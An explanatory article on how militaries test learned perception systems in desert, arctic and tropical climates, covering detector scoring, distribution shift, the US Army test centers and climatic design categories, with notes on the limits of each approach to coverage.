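# Testing military perception systems in desert, arctic and tropical conditions: test centers, field campaigns and their coverage

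## What a natural-environment test is, and what learned perception is

A natural-environment test is a trial of military equipment outdoors in a real climate rather than in a laboratory chamber. Armies run these tests because they may have to fight in places very different from where they design and build their equipment. They take trucks, radios, clothing and ammunition to hot deserts, cold regions and wet tropical forests, use them there, and record what breaks. Some of this work happens at test centers, which are permanent sites with ranges, courses, instruments and staff, such as the U.S. Army's desert center, Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The rest happens in field campaigns, which are limited periods of testing or data collection at one or more outdoor sites.

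Military equipment now includes learned perception, which is software trained on examples to detect, recognize or map what a sensor records. A drone camera may use it to mark vehicles in its image, and a driverless vehicle may use it to classify the ground ahead as track, brush or ditch. Like older equipment, these systems can fail because a lens fogs or a processor overheats. They can also fail when every part works, because the scene does not resemble the images on which developers trained the software. These failures need not come at the hottest or coldest hour, so tests traditionally built around extremes may miss them.

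### Chambers and the outdoors

A climate chamber is a closed room in which engineers set the temperature, the humidity and perhaps a few other factors. They can repeat a chamber test, change one factor at a time, and so trace a failure to its cause. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Engineering Design Handbook, Environmental Series, Part One, Basic Environmental Concepts* (1974) notes that field tests usually cost more, often deliver results later, and can obscure cause and effect because conditions are less closely controlled. The handbook also accepts crude laboratory substitutes, such as pebbles, which might replace hail in a test of impact damage.

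Chambers are poor at combining environmental factors. The handbook lists 21 natural and induced factors that significantly affect equipment, and engineers can very rarely generate all the relevant ones together. Some electronic components work in cold or under vibration alone, but their leads may break under both at once. Using the equipment can also add a factor. In the Arctic, for example, artillery fire can create ice fog, which then affects how crews can use the guns.

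The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Desert Environmental Test of General Supplies and Equipment* (1972) makes the same case for the desert. Laboratories can reproduce many desert stresses singly, but reproducing them all at once is difficult to impossible, and they may interact unpredictably. The document's storage test exposes packages to heat, sun, wind and dust together, after they have been shaken in transit. Testers first drive the supplies 150 miles on paved roads and 450 on secondary roads. They then store them until they have accumulated 9,300 degree-hours above 90°F (an hour at 100°F counts as ten), which takes roughly 40 to 60 days of desert summer. During storage, at least 120 vehicles pass on the upwind side, if possible on an unpaved road, to expose the packages to dust.

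Chambers also have difficulty reproducing long exposures. *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810*, published in the Journal of the IEST in 2005, reports the recollections of Herbert Egbert, an engineer who worked on several editions of MIL-STD-810, the U.S. military's standard for laboratory environmental tests. The tropical rainy season lasts six months, so a chamber test representing a year in the tropics would also take six months. Egbert and his colleagues thought users would never accept that, so they shortened the test to a length they admitted was arbitrary, which later proved too short. The chamber test also left out microbial growth, insects and animals. Egbert, who spent decades on the laboratory side, concluded that arctic, desert and tropical testing had "uncovered numerous critical problems not found during laboratory testing". This is a practitioner's judgment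 rather than a tally of failures.

Armies use both chamber and natural-environment tests, usually starting with the chamber, because there is no point in taking an item to a desert if it cannot survive dry heat in a laboratory.

### Developmental and operational tests

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its specification. Engineers start with components and software and work up to the complete system, as the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes. An operational test checks whether soldiers can use the system for its purpose in realistic conditions. The section of U.S. law titled *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". *Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the office this director heads (DOT&E), calls for, among other things, typical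 operators and maintainers, test articles that represent the production version, an adequate stand-in for the enemy, and the tempo expected in war.

A natural-environment test can be of either type. Suppose a specification requires a detector to find 90 percent of trucks within two kilometers in open desert. Engineers can drive trucks along a surveyed course and count how many the detector finds, and it may pass. A crew may then take the same detector on a mock mission against an opposing force that hides its trucks, and switch it off after an hour because of false alarms.

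The Pentagon has written separate guidance for developmental and operational testing of systems that contain AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing. The two kinds of testing may become less separate, because GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, has urged the Pentagon to require test plans that integrate them for weapon systems generally. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies by the end of the year.

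### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records reflected light, much as the eye does. It needs the sun or a lamp, and its image of the same truck changes with shadow, glare, season and the color of the ground.

Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects emit. Mid-wave infrared (MWIR) cameras work in the 3 to 5 micrometer band, where some reflected sunlight mixes with the emitted heat by day. Long-wave infrared cameras work at roughly 8 to 14 micrometers, where emitted heat dominates almost completely. Both work in darkness, but they need a difference in apparent temperature between an object and its background. A steel hull warms and cools at a different rate from soil, so once in the morning and again in the evening the two may look equally warm, and the vehicle fades from the image. Engineers call this thermal crossover, and it can happen even in mild weather.

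Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after two microseconds has hit something about 300 meters away, and many thousands of pulses produce a three-dimensional set of points. Lidar needs no outside light and measures shape directly, but dust, fog and falling snow also reflect pulses, and standing water may send none back.

To judge how well software interprets these data, testers need ground truth, meaning independently recorded facts about the scene, such as the type, position and range of each target. In a field collection, these can come from satellite-positioning loggers on the vehicles, surveyed markers, and a weather station with a synchronized clock. A cheaper method is to have people draw boxes around the targets in the images afterwards, but this biases the results. If a truck blends into the background so well that people can't see it, they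 leave it unmarked, and the detector's score doesn't drop for missing it.

### How developers train and score a detector

A detector begins as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, hundreds of millions in some vision models. Developers collect images and label them, marking each object of interest with a box and a class such as "truck" or "tank". A training program repeatedly runs the images through the function, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Because nobody writes down what a truck looks like, the model comes to rely on whatever regularities in the images separate trucks from everything else. If every truck in the collection stood on pale sand, pale sand may be one of those regularities.

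Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing and never train on it. The Department of Defense advises them to verify that this portion is statistically similar to the rest. Such a test can show whether a model has merely memorized its training examples. But if all the images come from one July, a high score is no evidence of how the model will perform in January. A held-out test for climate leaves a whole season, site or range out of the training data.

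Detectors are scored mainly on precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects that it finds. Accuracy, the fraction of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when targets are rare. The guidebook's example is a model that is 99.99999 percent accurate but useless because it always predicts no terrorist attack.

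Suppose a set of test images contains four trucks, and the detector reports five, each with a confidence value. Scorers usually count a report as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, often when the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Ranked from most to least confident, the reports look like this:

| Report | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
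| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Accepting only the two most confident reports gives no false alarms but misses two of the four trucks, while accepting all five finds three trucks and gives two false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. In this simple case, it is the average over the four trucks of the precision when each was found, with zero for the truck never found, which gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. If the images also contain two tanks, and the detector's first tank report is wrong, its second is right, and it never finds the other tank, average precision for tanks is (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over the classes, here (0.69 + 0.25)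 / 2 = 0.47. It runs from 0 to 1, and many authors print it as a percentage.

A single number cannot show whether a detector tends to miss targets or to report targets that aren't there, and the two faults are very different for a soldier. Some evaluations therefore report them separately. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses the false negative rate, which is one minus recall, and the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision. With all five truck reports accepted, the false negative rate is 0.25 and the false discovery rate is 0.40.

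### Why the extremes do not bound a model's errors

Test engineers describe what a system can do by its performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it works. An aircraft's envelope might include a range of altitudes and speeds and the weather in which it may fly. According to the Department of Defense, a physical system's behavior generally changes smoothly and rather slowly inside the envelope, and engineers know where to expect exceptions, such as at the speed of sound for aircraft and shells.

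That smoothness makes a test at the extreme valuable. Cold thickens an engine's oil and stiffens its rubber, and deeper cold does more of both. An engine that starts at −40°C will almost certainly start at −10°C, so one hard test can replace many easier ones. The inference has exceptions even for hardware. The U.S. Army Materiel Command pointed out that treating an item "worse" is not always well defined, since some heating may improve electronic equipment by driving off moisture. Still, engineers can use physics to judge reasonably well which conditions are harder.

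For a trained model there may be no such ordering. A visible-light detector receives pixels as input, not air temperature. Suppose developers train and test a detector in summer desert and arctic winter, and it does well in both. Images from a mild, wet autumn would show brown leaves, long shadows, mud on the hulls and puddles that reflect the sky. Autumn temperatures lie between those of the two tests, but the autumn images do not lie between images of sand and images of snow in any sense that would help the model.

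This is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. With many common machine-learning methods, according to the guidebook, a small change in the input can produce a large and sudden change in the output, and unacceptable performance can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions instead of only at its edges. Usually no theory predicts where. This undermines the usual way engineers keep testing manageable, which is to measure at chosen points and interpolate between them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when such interpolation works, and the lack of an underlying theory for machine-learning systems makes interpolation difficult.

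Temperature can be a poor guide to how difficult field conditions are for a perception system. In *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), detectors that searched for landmines in drone imagery scored higher in all three January sessions than in any of the three May sessions, with a mean mAP of 50.8 percent on a January afternoon and 29.3 percent at noon in May. Few people writing a climate requirement would have expected May to be harder, but two months are too few to establish a rule about seasons.

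Harsh weather can still degrade a model's performance. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared drone detectors on pairs of synthetic scenes that differed only in weather and season. Every adverse condition lowered performance on average, apparently because the detectors missed drones more often, not because they raised more false alarms. A detector that works in blowing snow has therefore passed a real test, but it may still fail on a clear day against a background that its training data lacked.

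So testers of learned perception have to ask how much of the range of conditions they have sampled, as well as how extreme those conditions were. Coverage is the share of the relevant combinations of place, season, light and weather that a campaign has sampled. Three types of terrain, four seasons and three times of day make 36 combinations, before counting weather. A campaign that tests in the morning, at noon and at night at one site in one season has sampled three of them.

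## The desert, arctic and tropical test centers and how they work

The U.S. Army has three centers for testing equipment in extreme climates, all of them under U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Yuma Test Center tests in the desert, the Arctic Regions Test Center tests in severe cold at Fort Greely in Alaska, and the Tropic Regions Test Center tests in the jungles of Panama and Suriname. A vehicle that has to work in all these climates may go to all three centers.

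The Alaskan center has changed its name twice, so its reports appear under different center names. After the Second World War, the Army sent task forces called Frigid and Williwaw to test equipment through the Alaskan winters of 1946 and 1947, then set up a permanent organization that became the Arctic Test Center. On July 1, 1976, it became the Cold Regions Test Center. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC history arctic vs cold regions*, the commander wanted a more accurate name because "arctic" suggested ice caps and trackless wasteland, while Fort Greely's weather was more like that of northern Europe, Siberia and much of China.

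The Army restored "Arctic" to the test center's name in the spring of 2024, this time to stress how extreme the conditions are. Mark Schauer, the proving ground's public affairs officer, used the old name in *Arctic Mobility Sustainment System tested at Army's Cold Regions Test Center* (April 15, 2024). He described the new name as a recent change in *New commander takes reins at U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center* (May 16, 2024).

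### Terrain, weather and test seasons

Yuma Proving Ground covers 1,300 square miles and has nearly 2,000 square miles of restricted airspace, according to its *YPG Premier*. The average daily high is 107°F (42°C) in July and 69°F (21°C) in January, according to the U.S. climate normals in *Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona*. The average high passes 100°F only from June to September, so those four months are the season for heat testing, though the ranges operate all year. About 3.5 inches of rain fall annually. The U.S. Army's *Yuma Test Center* counts 350 sunny days a year and calls the conditions almost perfect for testing. Clear skies make it easier to track a shell in flight, but cameras tested there will be exposed to very little rain, fog or overcast sky.

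Almost every test at Yuma needs weather data, and the meteorologists work in two shifts to supply them. *Accurate weather data critical to U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground test mission* (Schauer, 2023) describes their instruments. Balloons carry radiosondes, small packages that measure conditions aloft, and lasers measure cloud height up to 50,000 feet. Sonic anemometers, which use sound to measure wind speed, take a reading every tenth of a second. The meteorologists also record scintillation, the shimmer of light passing through turbulent air, because it disturbs laser targeting. Scintillation also blurs long-range camera images, so testers of learned perception could use the same record. Some munitions tests need a completely cloudless sky, and the meteorologists forecast windows for them. This makes sense for tracking a projectile, but it can skew the test schedule toward clear weather.

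Fort Greely's ranges cover more than 670,000 acres (about 1,050 square miles) in interior Alaska. Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson's *Cold Regions Test Center* (2012) gives an average winter low of −2°F (−19°C), an extreme of −63°F (−53°C) and 51 days of snowfall per winter. Army equipment must work without modification down to −25°F (−32°C), so an average winter night there is too warm to test that limit. "Extreme cold comes in windows," the test officer Stephan Krueger said in Schauer's *New Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle shows its stuff* (2022), and testers rush to fit their work into them, so the center often reserves large blocks of range time.

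U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported that when temperatures varied during a cold-weather test of the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armored vehicle, testers saved the coldest days for whatever the cold affected most and did other checks on milder days. This makes good use of a short season, but it also means that each kind of check is done mostly in one kind of weather. If testers assumed that cold has little effect on a camera's software, they would test the camera mostly on mild days.

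The long winter nights suit tests of night-vision equipment, and midsummer brings nearly 24 hours of light. In summer the staff make repairs, inspect equipment in long-term storage, and run tests that depend on latitude. *Above the Arctic Circle* (Zachgo, 2011) describes a team that drove up and down the highway north of the Arctic Circle at every hour of the day, comparing the positions measured by an artillery surveying system with control points that another team had surveyed earlier. The center also has a 3.26-mile paved oval track, a short airfield for drones, and a facility for testing surveillance equipment.

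The Tropic Regions Test Center owns no land and needs each host country's permission to test. In Panama it has road courses and a jungle trail where people carry the equipment being tested. Its Afobaka site in Suriname has roads, a landing strip for drones, and reliable electricity because it is next to the country's main hydroelectric dam. *The true austere tropics* (Henderson, 2026) describes triple-canopy forest, whose layers of tree crowns block sunlight and weaken radio signals. The Army has also tested in Hawaii, but Robert Dunn, a manager at the center, says Hawaii does not meet the test definition of tropical because it is too cool when it has enough rain and too dry when it is warm enough.

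It rains almost daily on Panama's Atlantic side, which gets about 2,000 millimeters (79 inches) a year, according to Henderson's *Equipment vs. the environment* (2026). Testers there seldom have to wait for wet weather, unlike their colleagues in Alaska, who have to wait for cold.

### How a vehicle test runs

In a reliability test, crews drive a vehicle for long distances while engineers record what breaks, after how many miles and on what kind of ground. Yuma has about 200 miles of surveyed road courses for these tests. The surfaces range from asphalt to desert washboard, whose close ridges shake a vehicle hard. Some hills have slopes of about 30 percent.

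The crew drives simulated missions over a mix of these surfaces. *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to Army continuous transformation* (Schauer, 2025) reports that the crew repeatedly checks the electronics, brakes, acceleration and steering. They also drive through a water basin and over a course that staff have tilled to raise as much dust as possible. Technicians periodically sample the vehicle's fluids for analysis.

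In performance tests, instruments record dozens of channels of data, including the movement and temperature of each road arm, the lever that connects a tracked vehicle's wheel to its hull. Engineers look for trends in these readings to estimate the normal rate of wear. If something unusual happens, they can identify where the vehicle was and what the ground was like, then drive the same stretch again. This method would partly work for cameras too. If a detector missed a truck at a certain bend, testers could use the position log to return there, though the light would probably be different.

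The Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV), a tracked carrier weighing about 80,000 pounds, has been tested at all three centers. It replaces the M113, which dates from the early 1960s. At Yuma, AMPVs ran simulated missions over paved, gravel and washboard courses, according to Defence Blog.

Testers in Alaska drove an AMPV more than 1,000 miles on roads and cross-country trails over the winter of 2021–22. The winter was mild for the area, though the temperature still fell below −35°F (−37°C). On the coldest days they prioritized cold starts, often after chilling the engine further with fans. Soldiers rode as patients in the medical evacuation version and helped find out how slippery its ramp became and whether they could operate the medical equipment in the cold.

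*AMPV undergoes intense testing at U.S. Army Tropic Regions Test Center* (Schauer, 2022) describes the center's first test of a tracked vehicle in the tropics since the 1980s. The AMPV stood exposed in Panama for 60 days before crews drove it over roads and through jungle that heavy rain had turned to deep mud, with a bulldozer ready to recover it. The crews deliberately left it dirty after each day's driving, as soldiers in combat might have to.

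The engineers in Panama could compare their results with those from Yuma and Alaska. The Alaskan and Panamanian tests appear to have overlapped, so the centers probably used different vehicles of the same type. AMPV testing was under way again in Panama in March 2026 (Henderson, 2026, *Yuma Proving Ground and Arctic Regions Command Groups visit Tropic Regions*).

Schauer gives the distance driven in Alaska but not the number of failures, so little can be inferred about reliability. If breakdowns come at a constant average rate, with a mean of M miles between them, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without one is e^(−1000/M), which is 5 percent when M is about 334. Even 1,000 miles without a breakdown would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the vehicle averages more than about 334 miles between breakdowns.

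Repeated laps of a test course are also less useful for testing learned perception than for testing mechanical durability. The twentieth lap wears a suspension roughly as much as the first, but the camera records mostly the same scenery.

### Exposure sites in the tropics

The tropical center also tests equipment by leaving it outdoors. It keeps exposure cages and storage bunkers in Panama and Suriname, some large enough for a combat vehicle. The Breakwater site is on the Caribbean coast at the Atlantic approach to the Panama Canal, where salt spray and frequent rain corrode metal quickly. Another site in Panama is further inland among grass and brush, and the cages in Suriname are in the jungle.

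Henderson describes a test in which a Humvee, a light military truck, was to spend a year at Breakwater to show what happens to vehicles carried on ships' decks. It stopped working after one month, with heavy oxidation on its hoses. After three months it was leaking badly and its brake pads would not release. How fast an item corrodes depends heavily on whether it faces the sea and whether it stands on soil or concrete.

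In another test, the staff left radios outside for six months after chamber tests had rated them resistant to water and humidity. Only one of the five transmitters still worked. Five transmitters are too few to estimate the failure rate well, since four failures are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 percent. But the result is strong evidence that passing the chamber test did not mean these radios could survive in Panama.

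Reliability drives and exposure tests find different faults. Causes are easier to identify in a drive, where engineers can link a fault to a particular jolt, slope or dust cloud, than in an exposure cage, where many factors act together for months. Months of exposure could reveal a camera's leaking seal or clouded window, but would reveal little about its recognition software unless someone also recorded images through the window as it deteriorated.

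### Effects on optics and sensors

Army testers already record many conditions that affect sensors. The U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-017 Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009) describes those found in cold regions, such as ice fog, which consists of suspended ice particles 20 to 100 micrometers across. Ice fog forms naturally at about −40°, and at somewhat higher temperatures where there is enough moisture and airborne dust or smoke, so it can gather over a convoy or a herd of animals. When it forms over a gun that has just fired, it spoils the crew's aim for the second round and reveals the gun's position to the enemy.

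In a whiteout, an overcast sky removes all shadows and the snow is about as bright as the sky, so the horizon disappears and only dark objects remain visible. Temperature inversions, in which warm air lies over colder air near the ground, can make objects look closer and higher than they are. A detector that estimates distance from an object's height in the image could therefore give the wrong distance, even with a clean lens.

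Cold also affects the equipment itself. Moisture from breath freezes on lenses and eyepieces, and water condenses on cold sights when soldiers bring them indoors. Displays are faint when first switched on, and most computers won't work until they are warmed. According to the procedure, snow, ice and frozen ground also dramatically change infrared and millimeter-wave radar signatures, which greatly reduces the effectiveness of sensors. The procedure is an overview for planning tests, so it gives no figures for the loss in detection range or accuracy. Testers of trained models could use it as a list of conditions to log with a timestamp for each image.

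The U.S. Army's *TOP-1-1-020, Test Operating Procedure* (2013) provides general guidelines for tropical testing, from which testers can write procedures for particular kinds of equipment. A brochure from the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command, the centers' parent organization, lists fungi, salt spray and triple canopy among the tropical stresses that a test chamber cannot duplicate. Fungus can grow on a lens, and the canopy leaves a camera with dim, patchy light. The command has sent target-acquisition sensors to the tropics and tested thermal weapon sights, night-vision goggles and laser target locators in Alaska. One photograph shows soldiers testing a thermal sight in January at −40°F.

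### Drones and electronic sights

Drones take up a growing part of the work at Yuma. The Army first tested counter-drone equipment there in 2015, according to Unmanned Airspace. Schauer (2026) reported in *New CsUAS designation for U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* that Yuma had become the main U.S. government range for testing and training against small drones by February 2026. Published measurements are much scarcer than reports of tests.

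Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long counter-drone experiment that ended at Yuma in September 2026, is a partial exception. In *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*, Emery (2026) reports 378 detections, 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one drone captured on the border. It is unclear whether these figures cover test flights, real incursions or both. We cannot calculate recall from them without the number of drones that flew, or precision without the number of false alarms. Emery also does not break the figures down by weather or time of day.

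In Alaska, cold limits how long small drones can fly. According to Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026), soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division found that below −20° many could fly for ten minutes or less at full throttle because their batteries drained so quickly. This is one unit's field experience, not a test center's measurement. Such short flights greatly reduce the image data a winter campaign can collect per day, and pilots may save their batteries for better weather.

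The Army and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent tester, have given different accounts of the Army's new rifles. The rifles' electronic sight, the XM157, uses a laser rangefinder and a ballistic computer to work out where to aim, but it does not recognize targets. The Army tested the rifles in early 2024 at Fort Greely, where the last urban marksmanship course began at −54°F (−48°C), according to the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Squad Weapon tested at Army's Cold Regions Test Center*. The Army's *Next Generation Squad Weapons complete desert environmental testing* calls the desert trials successful. *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025) describes DOT&E's finding that soldiers rated the sight poorly during testing in 2024. Both accounts may be right, since a sight can survive heat and cold and still be unpleasant or awkward to use.

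Most public accounts of the three centers come from the centers themselves. Schauer and Ana Henderson both work in the proving ground's public affairs office, according to the staff list in its newspaper, the *Outpost* (2026). The centers publish these accounts partly to persuade equipment developers to book tests. They have reason to describe dramatic failures in the jungle, which advertise the value of testing there, and less reason to list the faults of a vehicle that the Army is about to buy.

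The accounts are still good evidence of whether physical systems survive and function in real climates. They usually leave out how many items were tested, how often each failed, and how many hours of testing took place in each kind of weather. Published scores for a trained recognition model at any of the three centers, broken down by light or weather, are hard to find. Yuma is preparing its own data so that AI can help with the test mission, according to the U.S. Army's *Yuma Proving Ground remains at the forefront of Army transformation efforts*, but using AI in testing doesn't show how well the centers can test AI.

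### Access for private companies

Almost every American carmaker has used the test tracks at Yuma and Fort Greely, and the Fort Greely track in Alaska has had commercial customers since it opened in 2004, according to MilitarySpot's *Army Test Track Tests for Military and Private Industry* (2025). Weapons developers have had slower access. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said they usually wait 12 to 18 months, according to the Associated Press' *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026).

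On August 7, 2026, the Army opened five ranges to private firms for their own research and development. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) lists them as Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the West Cibola Range at Yuma, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a range complex in Morocco. Companies apply through a website and need no existing government contract. Driscoll promised access within 30 days of a request, but according to the Army's announcement, capacity is limited and a request does not guarantee the place or date a company wants. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that firms are expected to pay from their own research budgets.

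According to *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (Sampson, 2026), neither Fort Greely nor the tropical sites are on the list, and West Cibola accepts only drone and counter-drone tests for now. A small company with a new drone camera can therefore get desert images fairly easily. It could try for snow at Camp Grayling in winter but would have to make other arrangements for extreme cold or rainforest.

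### Test sites in other countries

Sweden's defense procurement agency runs the Vidsel Test Range, a large area of forest and bog near the Arctic Circle that foreign forces and companies also use. India has both hot desert and high mountains. Its engineers tested the Zorawar light tank in the desert in September 2024, and that December they fired its gun at a site above 4,200 meters, where thin air reduces both engine power and drag on the shell.

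Other countries test equipment abroad in climates they lack at home. Japan has tested a wheeled howitzer at Yuma, as DVIDS reported in December 2025. German soldiers fired a sniper rifle there in the July heat in 2016 because Germany has only a temperate climate, the German exchange engineer Martin Hummel told KJZZ (2016). Their army would have to judge how well the results applied to other deserts.

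## Climate categories and look-alike sites as a plan for coverage

Three test centers cannot reproduce every place where an army may fight, so planners need to decide which parts of the world each one represents. The U.S. Army has used two methods. It sorts the world into climatic design categories, standard classes of climate with limits on temperature and other factors, and engineers design equipment to those limits. It also looks for analogue sites, accessible places similar enough in climate and terrain to stand in for places that testers can't visit. Both methods were devised for engines, ammunition and rifles, and they suit a trained model less well.

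### From Siple's section to Army Regulation 70-38

In 1942 the Army's Quartermaster Corps set up an Environmental Protection Section under Major Paul Siple, a climatologist and Antarctic expert. In *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*, Ryerson, Page and colleagues describe a team that included meteorologists, geographers, biologists, foresters and soil scientists. The team put instruments on test sites and equipment, and wrote reports on climatic analogues (places with similar climates). In 1947 it produced MIL-STD-210, a standard on climatic extremes, which the Air Force took over in 1953.

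*Climatic Extremes for Military Equipment*, a report with the same title as that standard, sorted the hazards into seven stresses: heat and cold, humidity, precipitation, wind, penetration and abrasion, salt spray, and air pressure. For ground equipment, it proposed one set of conditions for worldwide use and others for arctic winter, hot desert and moist tropics, the three climates that the test centers now represent.

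The Army meanwhile wrote its own rules for ground equipment. A 1952 regulation covered rain, snow load and blowing dust as well as temperature, but a revision ten years later gave less weight to everything except temperature. The first version of Army Regulation 70-38, issued in 1969, described eight climatic design types, mainly by their temperature and how it changes over a day. Engineers could easily reproduce those changes in a chamber, and Ryerson and colleagues regard the regulation as a move away from outdoor testing.

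The 1979 revision made only minor changes to the temperatures. It covered optical equipment such as rangefinders (U.S. Army, 1979), so it applied to cameras at least as hardware. Major Army commands rejected several later attempts to describe the environment more fully when they reviewed them, and the next edition did not appear until 2020.

Other military documents use much the same climatic data. MIL-HDBK-310, a Pentagon handbook from 1997, supplies figures from which engineers derive their test conditions. It also implements STANAG 2895, a NATO agreement on climatic conditions, so allied designers can work from common values. The Department of Defense's laboratory standard MIL-STD-810H, *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, includes guidance on the world's climatic regions in Part Three. Engineers use the standard to choose test conditions for each item, as it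 does not impose any.

### How a daily cycle defines a category

A climatic design category is, for the most part, a 24-hour timetable of temperature and humidity. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature* gives two for hot places, both taken from the 1979 regulation. Hot Dry, or A1, represents the Sahara, the southwestern United States and similar deserts. Basic Hot, or A2, represents the wider areas around them. These are some of the hourly values:

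| Time | Hot Dry, outdoor air | Hot Dry, storage or transit | Basic Hot, outdoor air |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:00 | 32°C | 33°C | 30°C |
| 10:00 | 41°C | 51°C | 39°C |
| 13:00 | 47°C | 69°C | 43°C |
| 16:00 | 49°C | 70°C | 43°C |
| 20:00 | 42°C | 48°C | 38°C |

The storage column applies to equipment in places that the sun heats well above the outdoor air temperature, such as a closed container. To test a camera that must work in the open, technicians can run the outdoor cycle in a chamber, operate the camera continuously or only when it is hottest, and record whether it works.

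The peak of 49°C comes from a rule about how often equipment may face higher temperatures. The Department of Defense's *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* (MIL-HDBK-310, 1997) bases its values on the most severe month in the most severe region, excluding anomalous sites such as mountain tops. The 1-percent value is the temperature that the air reaches or exceeds for about 7 of the 744 hours in a 31-day month. In the Sahara it is 49°C. The 5-percent value, which the air reaches or exceeds for about 37 hours, is 46°C, so equipment designed for 49°C rather than 46°C stays within its limit for about 30 more hours of the hottest month.

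The handbook recommends starting with 1 percent for most factors, 0.5 percent for rainfall and 20 percent for cold. In central Greenland and the coldest part of Siberia, the 20-percent value is −51°C, so equipment designed to that value could face colder temperatures for about 149 hours of the worst month. The 1-percent value there is −61°C, but temperatures that low occur over a limited area. The recommended percentages date from a 1969 memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the agency developing the equipment may choose others. For items that a single exposure could make dangerous, such as ammunition, the handbook directs designers to rarer extremes.

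The rule is in effect about coverage, because equipment that passes should work in about 99 percent of the hours. This approach works for hardware, but most of the different scenes a recognition model will be used on occur in the other 737 hours of the month and the other eleven months.

### Why a cycle does not describe a place

Ryerson and colleagues accept that daily cycles are convenient, because a buyer can write one into a specification and an engineer can verify it in a chamber. They object that the cycle "inadequately describes the complete environment of any actual location", and that equipment had failed in recent operations because of the combined effects of air and ground. The handbook also warns that, unless it states otherwise, its values for one climatic factor don't occur at the same time or place as its values for another, so a design based on all the listed extremes together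 would not match any real location.

McDonald, Bacon and colleagues (2009), in *Global Physiographic and Climatic Maps to Support Revision of Environmental Testing Guidelines*, trace the problem to the Cold War. The Pentagon concentrated on humid, temperate Europe and treated everywhere else as an extreme, described mostly by maximum and minimum temperatures and daily cycles. These descriptions left out seasons, rainfall patterns, vegetation and terrain, which was probably the most important omission for ground forces.

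A rifle, for example, could pass the Hot Dry cycle and a standard dust test and still jam because desert dust reacts with its lubricant. Standard chamber tests blow finely ground silica, which is abrasive but doesn't react chemically, while desert dust also contains salts, carbonates, iron oxides and clays. *Developing Science-Based Testing* (McDonald, Spears and colleagues, 2012) reports that troops' M16 and M4 rifles had malfunctioned repeatedly, and that an analysis attributed jamming to a reaction between dust and gun lubricant. The presentation gives no failure counts, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs.

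### Nineteen operating environments

The proposed remedy was to classify whole environments. Doe, Bailey and colleagues presented a framework for this in *Natural Environments for Testing and Training* at an Army science conference in 2006, when the Army had forces in more than 120 countries. The framework was based on ecoregions, which are areas with similar climate and vegetation. A draft revision of Army Regulation 70-38 that used the same idea was ready in December 2008.

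The draft divides the land into four global military operating environments: polar, humid temperate, humid tropical and dry. It then subdivides these into 19 military operating environments, such as tundra, subarctic and rainforest. Fifteen closely follow existing ecological divisions. The other four (mountains, coasts, hot and humid coastal deserts, and the sea) were added because each causes particular trouble for equipment.

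Vegetation has a large part in this scheme because the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, who worked out the classification behind it, used plants as a proxy for climate. Few parts of the world had long weather records at the time. His choice happens to help anyone testing cameras, because a camera can record whether the ground is covered in grass, brush or forest, but not the annual rainfall.

For each environment, the draft describes 22 natural factors in three groups: atmosphere, terrain and biology. Its table for tundra gives a low temperature of −53°C and a high of 29°C, both at the 5 percent extreme, with 224 millimeters of precipitation a year and gusts of 71 knots. Low interior plains make up 40 percent of the area. The potential for mud is high, since water covers about half the ground in summer and permafrost lies beneath it. The plants are grass, sedges and brush, and insects are abundant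 in season. Someone planning a summer test would know from this table to expect bog and mosquitoes, which a cold-weather temperature cycle would not show.

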